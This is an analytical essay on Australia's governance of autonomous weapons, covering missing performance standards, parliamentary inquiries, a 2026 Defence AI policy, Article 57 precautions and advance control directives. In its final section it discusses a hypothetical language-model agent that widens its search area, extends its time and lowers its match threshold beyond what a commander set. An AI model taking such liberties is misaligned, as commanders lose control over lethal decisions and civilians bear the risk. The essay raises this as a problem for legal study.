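Australia and the ICRC would disagree about the farmland search. Stage six of Australia's system lets the commander set a limit, which could be two hours or six, if she honestly and reasonably judges the search lawful. The ICRC would bar her from sending the munition to search among civilian buildings, however careful her assessment. Australia's approach lets her act on what she knows that morning about the ground and the rockets that will hit the port if she waits, while the ICRC's protects the people in the shed if her information is out of date.

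Australia also disagrees with the ICRC and the campaign about human targets. The draft articles that Australia co-sponsored in 2023 would prohibit weapons designed to target civilians, but not weapons designed to find and kill enemy soldiers. The ICRC and the campaign would want such a weapon banned even if a commander limited it to, say, one trench for five minutes. Anyone who holds Caldwell's 2020 position would object even at the fenced launch site, where the munition has ten minutes and only launchers to select from, because the munition still selects the target.

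## The case that the structure is sound but its standards are missing

Whatever a person's role in an attack, the controls have to be good enough, and somebody has to decide what "good enough" means. A commander who sends a munition over farmland needs it to recognise launchers, and a supervisor with a video link needs it to abort in time. Sanders's 2024 assessment of Australia's approach centres on this need for a standard. She calls the nine stages "a useful scaffold" and says Australia now has to add specific legal standards to them.

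### A process without a pass mark

Many governments and alliances have published principles for military artificial intelligence (AI), for example that it should be reliable. Engineers also have technical standards for measuring an autonomous machine's performance, such as the IEEE P7000 series, which covers ethics in design. Sanders complains that very little connects the two. A tester who knows only that a weapon should be reliable has no score to look for, and a lawyer can't tell from a score of 98 out of 100 whether the weapon is lawful. The policy decision linking a score to a legal duty could be made within the stages of Australia's system, but Australia's 2019 account of those stages does not include one.

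Sanders counts the familiarity of the stages as a strength, but it also worries her because a state could adopt them "in a facile way". A defence department could relabel its existing offices, assign nobody to the particular problems of autonomy and never assess how the whole system handles an autonomous weapon. An outsider would struggle to distinguish that department from a conscientious one, because both would have a testing stage, a legal review and an after-action report.

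Sanders wants Australia to specify how well the machine must perform, how the checks at different stages interact, and which legal processes a machine may carry out. She says the standards must fit together so that people understand how each risk they accept affects the weapon's overall risk.

For example, suppose testers find that a munition mistakes one civilian truck in fifty for a launcher, and the legal reviewers accept that rate. Months later, a commander accepts a search area in which she expects ten civilian trucks. If the munition encounters all ten and its errors are independent, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a launcher is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Nobody knowingly accepted that risk, because the reviewers considered the error rate for a single truck and the commander considered how few civilian trucks were in the area.

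A standard could connect the two decisions. If Defence set a ceiling of 5 per cent for each search, the commander could accept two civilian trucks in the area (a risk of about 4 per cent) but not three (about 6 per cent). She would then have a reason to shrink the area, wait for traffic to clear or ask for a better munition. The 5 per cent figure is arbitrary, as IHL does not set a number, and a risk that is acceptable when rockets are about to hit a crowded port may be unacceptable when the target is an empty truck.

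The second gap concerns limits that must remain in force from one stage to the next, such as the legal reviewers' harbour restriction. The kind of rule Sanders wants would specify when an order is enough to enforce such a limit, and who checks that the limit still applies after an update.

The third gap is the hardest to fill. Sanders takes up a question from Jeroen van den Boogaard, who also writes on military AI and the law, about which decisions "are not to be delegated to algorithms". It seems acceptable to let an algorithm match the outline of a truck to a launcher but not, at least on present evidence, to let it decide whether the expected harm to a family is excessive. Many decisions fall between these two, such as whether a truck beside a shed is still worth attacking. According to Sanders, people from the Australian government, universities and the defence industry made the same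 point at a conference at the University of Queensland, so at least some of those who work with the system share her diagnosis.

A defender of the government has two reasonable replies. First, Sanders is asking for something that states have barely attempted for any weapon. She concedes that acceptable legal risk is "an unexplored area" in weapons reviews generally. Second, Defence may have thresholds that it keeps secret, since an enemy who knew that a munition aborts when it detects another vehicle within 50 metres could protect every launcher by parking a civilian car beside it.

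Defence has good reason to keep the numbers secret. It could still publish how officials choose them, the rank of the person who approves them and the list of judgments reserved for people, because doing so would not help an enemy very much.

### What Defence told Parliament

Two inquiries by the Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade gave Defence an opportunity to explain its standards. In the first, on Defence's annual report for 2022–23, the department said its system of controls "enables effective management of risks" at the operational and technical levels. The chapter published by the Parliament of Australia records no measure that Defence used to judge effectiveness.

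Outside witnesses were less satisfied. The Law and the Future of War Research Group at the University of Queensland called Defence's management of AI policy "confused and convoluted" and asked for more openness about who was responsible for it. Its research lead, Rain Liivoja, still thought existing IHL was a sufficient foundation, though he said many of its rules might need "renewed interpretation" for new technologies. His position is close to Sanders's, since a state can accept the law as adequate and still have a lot of work to do before an engineer or commander can apply it to a particular machine.

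The parliamentary subcommittee was persuaded that existing law, including Article 36, can regulate these weapons. But it also said that Defence "will need to develop" test and evaluation frameworks to verify systems before they enter service, and to design them so that users are less likely to trust them too much. It strongly urged Defence to keep meeting its duty to review weapons, but its chapter on autonomous weapons contained no formal recommendation.

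The committee returned to the subject in its inquiry into the 2023–24 annual report. Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* recommends that the government ensure regulations on Defence's use of autonomous systems "are fit for purpose" and have due regard for IHL (Recommendation 19). The committee was satisfied that the ADF was complying with international policy, despite saying it had received "limited evidence" about how Defence specifically ensures compliance. It may have had good reason to trust Defence, but an outsider can learn little from its satisfaction about the quality of the controls.

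One sign of more detailed work came from RAND Australia, which told the second inquiry that the ADF had revised its guide to legal reviews. The guide now has a three-part framework, which keeps the traditional review and adds a "functional review" for technologies such as autonomous systems and AI. The functional review could be the right place for the thresholds Sanders wants, because a reviewer who examines each function can assess separately how well a munition identifies a launcher and how reliably it aborts. RAND did not say what scores the reviewers require.

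Michael Ryan, a retired major general, told the committee that Australia was not starting from nothing. He said military institutions have "5,000 years of history" in establishing trust, overseeing subordinates and confirming accountability, and that the task is to translate that knowledge for AI. He is right that the ADF already knows how to decide whom to trust with a dangerous job. But an instructor can ask a young officer why she chose a target and expect her to apply the lesson in the next village, whereas a munition that works properly around one village may fail at another because the roofs are a different colour. To translate its knowledge, the ADF would have to work out which of its existing methods still provide evidence about a machine.

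### What the Human Rights Commission asked for

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23* (2024), a submission to the first inquiry, made four recommendations:

- An informed human must be "in the loop" whenever any part of the Australian military uses an autonomous weapon system.
- Australia should develop national policy and regulation on how it develops, tests and uses lethal autonomous weapons, in line with both human rights law and IHL.
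- Australia should adopt its own operational definition of these weapons.
- The ADF should work openly with the Commission to get outside advice on human rights and IHL when it plans for such systems.

The Commission argued that Australia can write its own definition of autonomous weapons without an international one, as China has done. It also thought the government could no longer call regulation premature, because in November 2023 Australia had voted for a General Assembly resolution that stressed the urgent need to address the problems these weapons raise.

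The second and third recommendations would suit Sanders well. The first differs because it settles the question of delegation at once and would prohibit any weapon that cannot work with such a person. The Commission agreed that controls should cover a weapon's whole life but wanted "a significant focus" on its operation. It noted that in a 2020 commentary for the CCW, Australia had appeared to resist measures requiring a human to make "trigger-pull" decisions.

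The Commission called Article 36 reviews "a critical safeguard", but its account of how they work includes no required level of performance. Reviewers typically establish whether an item is a weapon, describe its normal use at the time, set out its technical details, and assess it against legal principles that the International Court of Justice stated in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. They may well set a required level of performance case by case when they apply those principles, but outsiders cannot check, because no state has to disclose the result of a review and no mechanism ensures that a state conducts one.

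Some of the Commission's other arguments are weaker. It wrote at length about the errors of facial recognition, which would matter greatly for a weapon that targets individuals but hardly at all for one that targets missile launchers. It also argued that AI can never comply with proportionality because it cannot understand the value of human life. Moyes found the same mistake in other critics' arguments, since the duty binds people rather than machines.

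### The 2026 policy

Since Sanders wrote, Australia has published its principles for responsible military AI. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers AI from research to decommissioning, in offices as well as in weapons. Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported its release on 19 March. The policy cites both parliamentary inquiries in a footnote as examples of outside oversight, but contains no response to Recommendation 19.

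Defence commits to lawful use, a set of values, and controls in proportion to the risk. The values include individual accountability, consideration of the effects on people, explainability and reliability. The controls are "layers of policies, processes, training, and procedures", including after-action evaluation. This is recognisably the system of control that Australia described to diplomats in 2019, and Defence now instructs its own staff to follow it.

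The main new element is the Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for an AI capability in its current state. The role passes from one official to another over the technology's life, and Defence must document each transfer. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must record and accept the technology's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them to the next officer. When AI is going into a weapon, Defence staff must also seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" to determine when reviews are necessary.

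The table compares the policy with what Sanders asked for.

| Gap | What the 2026 policy requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the machine | AI must "perform reliably against well-defined use cases", with provision for failure | How reliable a weapon must be, and who chooses the figure |
| Limits carried between stages | Officials document risks and limitations and pass them on at each handover | How a limit reaches the commander on an operation, and what stops her from exceeding it |
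| Judgments reserved for people | A Defence official is always accountable, and human judgement is "central" | Which judgments a person must make, and when |

The policy does most to close the second gap. A project official who knows that a munition confuses ferries with warships must now record that before handing it over. But the policy's examples of relevant posts are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who acquire and maintain equipment. The commander who activates the munition is not among them and depends on a more general requirement that the Accountable Officer ensure users receive training and support in proportion to the risk.

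Defence lets the Accountable Officer choose a "control model", which describes how people and machines interact and how human control operates. The examples range from direct human oversight to machine–machine teaming, and the choice depends on the technology's purpose, capabilities and limitations. An officer could require a person to approve every target or let a munition search by itself, and both choices might comply. Weapons need a more specific standard, although this flexibility is sensible for a policy that also covers payroll software.

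The policy also does not meet most of the Human Rights Commission's requests. It defines AI, using a definition taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but does not define an autonomous weapon, so a munition that follows simple fixed rules might fall outside the policy. The policy does not require a human in the loop, and its list of outside overseers includes parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General but not the Commission.

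An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, says Australia has "the right policy" but cites an assessment that it is thin on implementation. The article notes that the ADF is still reviewing how to turn the principles into an operational standard. Such a standard would naturally belong in the ADF's doctrine on targeting or on the law of armed conflict, but neither yet resolves the problem the article raises, in which an ally's AI tool recommends a target and an Australian soldier has seconds to authorise the strike. That soldier can still approve or refuse the strike. With a searching munition, the commander would need a comparable standard before launch, when she has more time but knows less about the target.

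Defence has had only a few months to write the detailed guidance. The United States adopted its principles for military AI in 2020 and took two years to produce a detailed implementation strategy, so a delay in Australia is not by itself evidence of the facile adoption that Sanders feared. It would be evidence if, several years from now, autonomous weapons were already in service and the policy were still the most specific public document.

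Other proposals suggest what the missing standards might contain. Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, a policy brief, recommends that Defence authorise higher-risk AI only after its unified data system, OneDefence, meets explicit thresholds for data standards and interoperability. This is the kind of gate Sanders has in mind, but good data is only a precondition, because a munition with excellent data may still mistake a ferry for a warship. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, by the same author, argues that Australia should publicly name certain decisions it will not automate. Its model is the affirmation by the United States and China that humans will keep the final decision in nuclear command and control. Australia has no nuclear weapons, so it would have to find its own equivalent, and the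 obvious candidates are less clear-cut than a nuclear launch.

### Whether Geneva will supply the standards

Australia might prefer to wait for an international text. In its November 2025 paper for the CCW parties, Australia expressed confidence that the convention is "equipped to address new weapons technologies" and promised to do its utmost to help the expert group succeed, but proposed no standards of its own.

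The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised it for the committee preparing the review conference, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons and on a requirement for human judgement and control, including how people exercise it. They also agreed on measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures are based on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

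Any party could have blocked the report, so Australia at least accepted its wording. The text helps with Sanders's question because it makes understanding the effects a condition, but it does not establish how certain a commander has to be. Russia told the same meeting that states should decide the specific forms and methods of control for themselves. Austria wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches" and complained that a few delegations had secured the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

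A News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, urged states to produce "the strongest possible" instrument in the two years they gave the group in November, and that the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Even if the group succeeds, diplomats are unlikely to agree on how often a weapon may mistake a truck for a launcher. National governments would probably have to set such standards themselves under any treaty. Australia has little reason to delay setting its own, particularly as it is already buying uncrewed aircraft and submarines that could carry weapons.

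### The Ghost Bat

The MQ-28A Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet that Boeing Australia and the Royal Australian Air Force developed to work with crewed aircraft. In December 2025 the government announced that it would spend a further A$1.4 billion on an initial operational fleet. In November, Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan had told the parliamentary committee that the aircraft had flown "170-odd hours in over 100 flights". He called it "semi-autonomous" and said that "we always have a person in control of it", either at a ground station or in another aircraft.

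"In control" could mean that a person steers the aircraft, approves each missile launch or can order it home. If a person approves every target, the Ghost Bat is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used in Geneva, even if its flight is automated. It might be one if the person can only order it home. Hogan was describing the aircraft's movement, so his remark is weak evidence about who would authorise a shot.

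News reports in December 2025 described a Ghost Bat firing an air-to-air missile at a target drone. The chapter published by the Parliament of Australia covers the funding announced that month but not the firing, and does not identify who authorises weapon use. If the practice Hogan described extends to weapons, someone at the ground station or in an accompanying aircraft would presumably give permission to fire.

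The Human Rights Commission could not tell from public information in 2024 whether the Ghost Bat was a lethal autonomous weapon. It noted that Defence had named the aircraft after a predator that hunts and kills prey in the air and on the ground. The name is weak evidence, but the Commission had to interpret press releases because Defence had published nothing better.

The flight figures are also less informative than they appear. Even if none of the 100 flights had shown a certain fault, a standard statistical rule implies that the fault could still occur on up to about 3 per cent of similar flights (at 95 per cent confidence). The flights are also better evidence of whether the aircraft can fly safely than of whether it can distinguish a hostile jet from an airliner. A successful missile test would be a single trial, which a system that failed half the time would have a 50 per cent chance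 of passing.

Applying Sanders's questions to this aircraft would produce fairly ordinary rules. Defence could require trials of whether the Ghost Bat rejects airliners and friendly aircraft as targets, with a minimum score before anyone arms it. It could require the aircraft to hold fire when it loses its link. It could also require a person to approve each target, name the post with that authority and specify what the person must know first. Control may pass from a ground station to a fighter crew in mid-flight, so the rules would also have to establish who may approve a shot during the handover. The 2026 policy covers handovers between officials over a technology's life but has no specific rule for handovers that take only seconds.

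If Hogan's description is accurate and covers weapons, a rule that a person must approve each shot would change little for the air force, because it would only write down existing practice. The Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine that the navy is buying for A$1.7 billion, is a harder case. The committee describes it as able to strike targets, whereas the Human Rights Commission had been unable to tell whether the "underwater effects" in an earlier announcement meant attacks. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so an operator may be out of contact with a submerged vehicle for long periods. The navy could require the vehicle to surface or otherwise make contact before attacking, which might reveal its position, or let it attack within limits set before departure. The 2026 policy gives the Accountable Officer no rule for choosing between these options.

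## Can the judgments the law requires be made in advance?

A submerged vehicle can lawfully attack within limits set before departure only if someone on shore could make the required legal judgments before it left. The same condition applied to the commander at the port, who had finished making her judgments by half past four. For Australia, most of the rules on those judgments are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which lists the precautions an attacker must take.

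### Whom Article 57 binds

The article opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, points out that this covers troop movements as well as attacks. (He was a legal adviser at the ICRC but wrote in his own name.) The next duties apply only to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must:

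- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm
- refrain from launching an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm

The article then requires an attack to be "cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but it no longer refers to planners or specifies who must do this. The ICRC's online casebook also treats cancellation as a general duty and lists the planners' duties as additional ones. Quéguiner thinks the duty to cancel personally binds every member of the armed forces who learns something the planners did not know.

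Governments argued about the words "plan or decide" when they negotiated the Protocol. Jensen (2020) recounts in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the Swiss delegation feared the wording would burden junior personnel with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors. According to the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, a very large majority nevertheless wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. The duties therefore fall on whoever makes the decision, whatever their rank.

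Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, helps Australia's case by extending responsibility for precautions to commanders at every level and even to the people who research, build, review and approve a weapon. This probably goes too far. An engineer who chose a recognition threshold eight years ago, before there was any fighting over a port, did not plan or decide upon an attack there. In remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL (2021)), a speaker at a round table in Sanremo ties the duty to people who have both the authority and the practical capability to take precautions. The commander and her planners meet that test, as does the operator if she is allowed to recall the munition.

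Jensen's main argument is that Article 57 requires a certain analysis, not human judgment, and that a machine may one day do this analysis as well as a person or better. The text partly supports him, because it never mentions human judgment. But it places the duties on "those who plan or decide", which is hard to read as including a munition. In remarks on IHL for the Geneva talks, the organisation Article 36 (2015) rejected the idea that machines "apply legal rules", because computation is not the same as human reasoning within a society.

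Australia cannot easily adopt Jensen's argument, since it has agreed with five partners that international humanitarian law places no obligations on machines. It needs to make the narrower claim that a person can complete the legal analysis before the weapon is activated.

### One activation or each engagement

These duties apply to "an attack", so the number of judgments a commander must make depends on what counts as an attack. *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), a paper for a conference on cyber conflict, sets out the two extremes. If each shot is an attack and a commander must make a legal determination for each attack, the law rules out autonomous weapons altogether. If each activation is an attack, a single determination can cover a great deal of autonomous activity.

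There are problems both with treating every shot as a separate attack and with requiring a judgment only at activation. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, entered service in 1980. As Sari (2026) describes it, the system searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement cycle. If every shot were a separate attack, its normal use would have been unlawful for more than forty years, and few states would accept that. If a judgment were required only at activation, one judgment could cover a swarm that searched for targets across a province for a week, and a commander could make fewer judgments by using a weapon that carried more fuel.

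The advocacy group Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several uses of force within limits of time and space, but worries that increasing autonomy will stretch the concept of an attack. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* summarises another compromise, proposed by the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik. He would treat strikes as one attack if they are close enough in time and space, with the context determining how close they must be. In his worked example, counting by target gives eight attacks, while his method gives five.

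Suppose the commander at the port had launched all twelve munitions at once. Three that dived on one farmyard within a minute might form a single attack, while a fourth that struck nine kilometres away an hour later would be another. But she could not have counted these attacks at half past four. If she must do a legal analysis before each attack, she has to either set limits so tight that anything the munitions do will still be one attack, or keep some way of pausing them. Kwik's method therefore works better as a guide to setting limits than as a way of counting attacks afterwards.

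A single munition that destroys itself makes one attack on any of these views, so the dispute is about when the attack takes place. Quéguiner writes that verification belongs to the planning stage, but that the attacker must update the information if time passes before the actual attack. On the ICRC's view that an attack begins at activation, the commander had to update her information by half past four. Her photographs were already about twelve hours old by then, so she should have asked whether another check was feasible. If the attack began only with the dive, another eighty minutes had passed without an update.

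Australia's declaration to the Protocol, reproduced in a World Intellectual Property Organization database, bears on both questions. It defines military advantage as the advantage of the attack "considered as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts", which favours a broad view of what one attack includes. It also says that commanders must base their decisions on the information available "at the relevant time". It does not define that time, but because it concerns people making decisions, the moment of activation is the more natural reading. The declaration states Australia's own understanding, so it is better evidence of the government's position than of what the treaty means for everyone.

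### Distinction in a place that changes

People make some of the judgments that distinction requires well in advance, when they choose the class of target and the criteria for recognising it. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) describes a process that then runs without human engagement inside an "envelope" of time and space. Sensors produce data, software analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the data meet certain conditions. People choose the conditions and the envelope, but other things can move in and out of the envelope.

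The conditions are also only a substitute for knowing what the target is. Quéguiner criticises American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 for a similar reason. US forces used intercepts of satellite phones to locate the leaders, but a phone may change hands before the bomb arrives. The outline of a launcher is much better evidence than the position of a phone, although a civilian truck may have nearly the same outline.

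The share of flagged objects that are wrongly flagged depends heavily on what else is in the area. Suppose a detector correctly flags 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects. When the commander activates the munition, the area contains 20 launchers and 80 other objects. On average, the detector flags 19 launchers (0.95 × 20) and 0.8 other objects (0.01 × 80), so about 4 per cent of the flagged objects are wrongly flagged (0.8 of 19.8).

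Traffic then brings in 900 more objects, none of them a launcher. The detector still flags 19 launchers, but it now also flags 9.8 other objects (0.01 × 980). About 34 per cent of the flagged objects are therefore not launchers (9.8 of 28.8), although the weapon and its test results have not changed.

The table shows what some limits would do, assuming the traffic arrives at a steady rate over ninety minutes. The last column is also the chance of a mistake if the munition dives on one flagged object chosen at random.

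| Situation | Launchers | Other objects | Launchers flagged | Others flagged | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At activation | 20 | 80 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4% |
| After ninety minutes of traffic | 20 | 980 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 34% |
| Shorter search: ten minutes of traffic | 20 | 180 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 9% |
| Half the area, with half of everything in it | 10 | 490 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 34% |
| Half the area, leaving out the busy road | 10 | 40 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
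| Full traffic, but the munition aborts unless a second sensor agrees | 20 | 980 | 18.1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| No traffic, but 18 launchers drive away | 2 | 80 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 30% |

A shorter search helps because less traffic arrives before it ends. A smaller area halves the number of wrong flags, but it improves the odds that any one dive is at the right target only if the commander excludes the part where the civilian vehicles are. Limiting the munition to one engagement prevents a second mistake but does not improve those odds.

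The abort rule in the table assumes a second sensor that confirms 95 per cent of the launchers, rejects 90 per cent of the wrong flags, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If both sensors mistake the same long trailer for a launcher, most of the benefit disappears.

The last row matters for the port because the launchers there drive away after firing. The share of wrong flags rises to 30 per cent even though no civilian vehicles enter the area, so a rule that stopped the search in heavy traffic would not help.

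Some targets, such as radars, are far easier to tell apart from their surroundings. Jensen cites the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for enemy radars and can stay in the air for up to nine hours. If a detector of this kind wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 other objects, about 0.5 per cent of its flags would be wrong with the full traffic in the table. The commander could then make much more of the judgment in advance, at least about whether the target was military, but the radar signal would not show who was near the radar.

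The law sets no maximum error rate, but Quéguiner writes that a commander may attack only when all the available information has convinced her that the target is military, and that she must seek more information if in doubt. A one-in-three chance of hitting something else would be hard to reconcile with that standard. She can still judge in advance, but she has to forecast what will be in the area at the end of the search as well as at the start.

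The error rates may also change. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* gives the example of a ground vehicle whose software is 95 per cent confident that it has detected an enemy truck. This figure is the software's confidence about one object, not the share of trucks it finds, and it may be reasonable in conditions like those of its training. In fog, the software might identify every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy could deceive it with cardboard cut-outs.

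### Choosing the weapon and weighing the harm

Nobody can change a munition's warhead during its dive, so people have to choose the weapon beforehand. Quéguiner argues that a state need not buy the most precise weapons available, but must use the precise weapons it has when this is practically possible. Under the looser approach in a 1994 Australian military manual that he quotes, a force that owned precision weapons did not have to prefer them every time, and the choice was left to the commander.

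Commanders can also choose the hour of an attack in advance. In the Second World War, Allied bombers attacked factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In 2003, American forces tried to bomb Iraqi cities at night, after people had left the streets. The rule at the port that searches must take place before sunrise is based on the same idea. It protects people who keep to a routine, but not those who have just fled back to their farms.

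Proportionality is harder to settle in advance because both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can change. A commander can limit the harm she will accept, for example by allowing damage to an empty shed but no expected deaths. She can also estimate the advantage of destroying a typical launcher, but if another unit has already wrecked the one being attacked, even slight harm might be excessive.

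Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who suggests that the law's terms may be deliberately vague, to leave room for context and expert judgment. If so, software that must learn from precise labels may never get a reliable label for "proportionate". This is a serious problem for Jensen, who expects weapons to apply the rule themselves. It affects Australia's approach less, because there the commander judges proportionality and the munition only checks the conditions she has set. However, she can then take into account only the facts she has anticipated.

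Experience in Iraq in 2003 supports both sides of the argument. Quéguiner reports, from research by Human Rights Watch, that American forces usually assessed civilian harm fairly well for targets they had planned in advance. When targets appeared suddenly, the forces often lacked the time to assess the harm precisely enough, which led to disproportionate bombing. An assessment made in advance can evidently be better than one rushed just before an attack. But the planners had studied known places, whereas a munition that searches for its target attacks one that appears suddenly.

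Quéguiner accepts that people will have to assess sudden targets quickly, using criteria they chose beforehand, which is close to what Australia needs. He adds that a fast procedure must still allow practical precautions. The port munition probably does not, given its 50-metre rule and a picture that arrives during the dive.

Judging an attack as a whole gives Australia some further support. Suppose planners order the destruction of every bridge over a river to stop an advancing army. A tank driver may think that the harm at his bridge outweighs its value, but the operation gains its main advantage only if all the bridges fall. Somebody above him has to weigh the harm against that advantage, and can do so before the first shot. But with one munition and one launcher, the whole attack is a single dive, so the harm to the families in the shed cannot be averaged over a larger operation of this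 kind.

Quéguiner also does not treat the planners' judgment as final. If the tank driver notices that fleeing civilians have taken refuge under the bridge, he must at least suspend the attack so that they can leave or his superiors can confirm the order in the new circumstances.

### Cancelling an attack that nobody is watching

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack assumes that people will sometimes learn things the plan did not include. In April 1999, after NATO had attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times, its planners began to doubt that the vehicles were military. They suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. It found civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO cancelled the remaining attacks. In the same campaign, according to a NATO briefing, a pilot who had already released a guided weapon at a radar noticed a church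 nearby and steered the weapon into some woods.

Australia's 1994 manual gave a similar example, which Quéguiner repeats. An aircrew with orders to destroy a command centre discovers a protective emblem on the building, such as a red cross. The crew must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. Quéguiner concludes that instructions issued in advance "can never be definite". This is probably the passage in his article that is hardest to reconcile with finishing the legal work before activation.

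Jensen accepts that some attacks, such as firing a missile or a shell, cannot be called back, and says the duty to keep checking applies until launch. But he also writes that all autonomous weapons "must have the capacity to cancel or suspend an attack", using evidence from outside or from their own sensors. He evidently does not treat an eighty-minute search as equivalent to a shell's flight. If he did, the duty would end at launch, and nobody would have to respond to new facts during the search, however long it lasted.

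A commander and her engineers can program a munition in advance to cancel an attack in some circumstances. It can abort if it detects a person within 50 metres or a red cross on a roof, or if its time runs out. Such a rule works only if somebody foresaw the circumstance and the sensors can detect it. Nobody foresaw that families would be in the packing shed, and the sensors could not detect them. With a recall signal, an attack can be cancelled for a reason nobody foresaw, but somebody must still learn of that reason in time.

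The words "becomes apparent" might seem to give an advantage to a force that uses a weapon that sends back no pictures. The duty to take precautions when choosing a weapon partly offsets that advantage. But a commander who has no better weapon and no time to get one may have done everything feasible, and the families may still die.

### Advance control directives

Devitt has made the most detailed proposal for recording a commander's judgments beforehand. She calls the document an advance control directive, after the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. It would govern an autonomous system whenever people could not communicate with it or intervene.

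The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would run the planned mission many times, slowing down events that happen too fast for people to follow and speeding up those that would bore them. The finished document would describe, among other things:

- the weapon's abilities and vulnerabilities
- the terrain, weather and other conditions for which it is suitable
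- the missions it may carry out, and within what parameters
- the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for each function
- the records it must keep for review afterwards

The system would compare what it sensed with the scenarios in the directive, act within the permissions for those scenarios and report when communications resumed. Devitt also wants commanders involved while engineers are designing a weapon, so that its limits reflect what commanders will need to know.

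Such a directive would improve on use parameters alone because the commander would have to write down her assumptions. At the port, the directive could state that the farms were empty the previous afternoon and that permission lapses if anyone reports people returning. The patrol would then know that its report mattered, and the operator would know what to do with it. Devitt adds that a commander who receives only partial information has not really made the decision she is responsible for.

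Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison is less encouraging. She cites extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to produce the results that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life, and even long conversations rarely anticipate what will happen. Devitt replies that designers can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions, and that it will not depart from its instructions. The restrictions may help if they keep the system in simple surroundings. But following instructions does not solve the medical problem, which arises because circumstances change. A munition that followed its instructions perfectly would still have dived beside the shed.

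An advance control directive also differs from a medical directive because it applies when nobody is available to interpret it. A medical directive guides a relative and a doctor, who can interpret it at the bedside when something unexpected happens. The patient also accepts risks to herself, while the commander accepts them on behalf of people who have not been asked.

Devitt argues only that if the use of a particular autonomous weapon is justified, it should have a directive. She does not claim to have solved the legal question, and her chapter sets no legal requirements or operational limits. Her less controversial examples include rules for torpedoes sent to disable a ship and for robots that search for trapped miners. A directive would be a good way to record an advance judgment and check it later, but whether that judgment can be made in advance depends on the weapon and where it is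 used.

### When software interprets the order

A commander who relies on a directive also assumes that the weapon will apply its terms as intended. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026), a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, examines agents built on large language models, which may not do so. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. An agent of this kind is a program that receives a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps, uses other tools and tries again if the result falls short.

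In one of her examples, a commander believes a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks the agent to work out which. Nobody has programmed that task in advance. The agent decides which sensors to use, how to treat conflicting reports, how much confidence is enough and when to ask a person. It may also remember that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of a vehicle, and so accept a weaker match next time.

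Davidovic argues that initiative and interpretation move from people to the software. The commander still states the goal, but the agent divides it into smaller goals and may rearrange them as the situation changes. As a modest minimum, she proposes that human judgment must be part of the explanation of why a particular target was hit. She thinks some agents that combine battlefield data or manage a battle cannot meet this minimum.

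She considers the objection that people already exercised judgment when they developed and tested the agent, which is close to Australia's reliance on the early stages. She accepts that people need not decide at every step, but argues that a judgment can become too distant from its result. She adds that as an agent's goals and memory change, the developers' and the commander's intentions may no longer explain the strike.

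This argument does not apply to the munition at the port, because the munition's criteria were fixed and the commander's decision to search for launchers in that area is an important part of why it dived. Davidovic accepts that human judgment can reduce the risks from object recognition on expendable munitions. The case would be different if the commander told an agent to "protect the port this morning" and the agent chose the search area, extended the time and lowered the threshold for a match. Australia's system gives those decisions to people under the use parameters.

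Changing the threshold would alter the illustrative calculation even in a quiet area. If the agent accepted weaker matches and its rate of wrong flags rose from 1 to 3 per cent, the 80 original objects would produce 2.4 wrong flags instead of 0.8. About 11 per cent of all flags would be wrong, up from 4 per cent, although the commander had approved the search based on the earlier figure.

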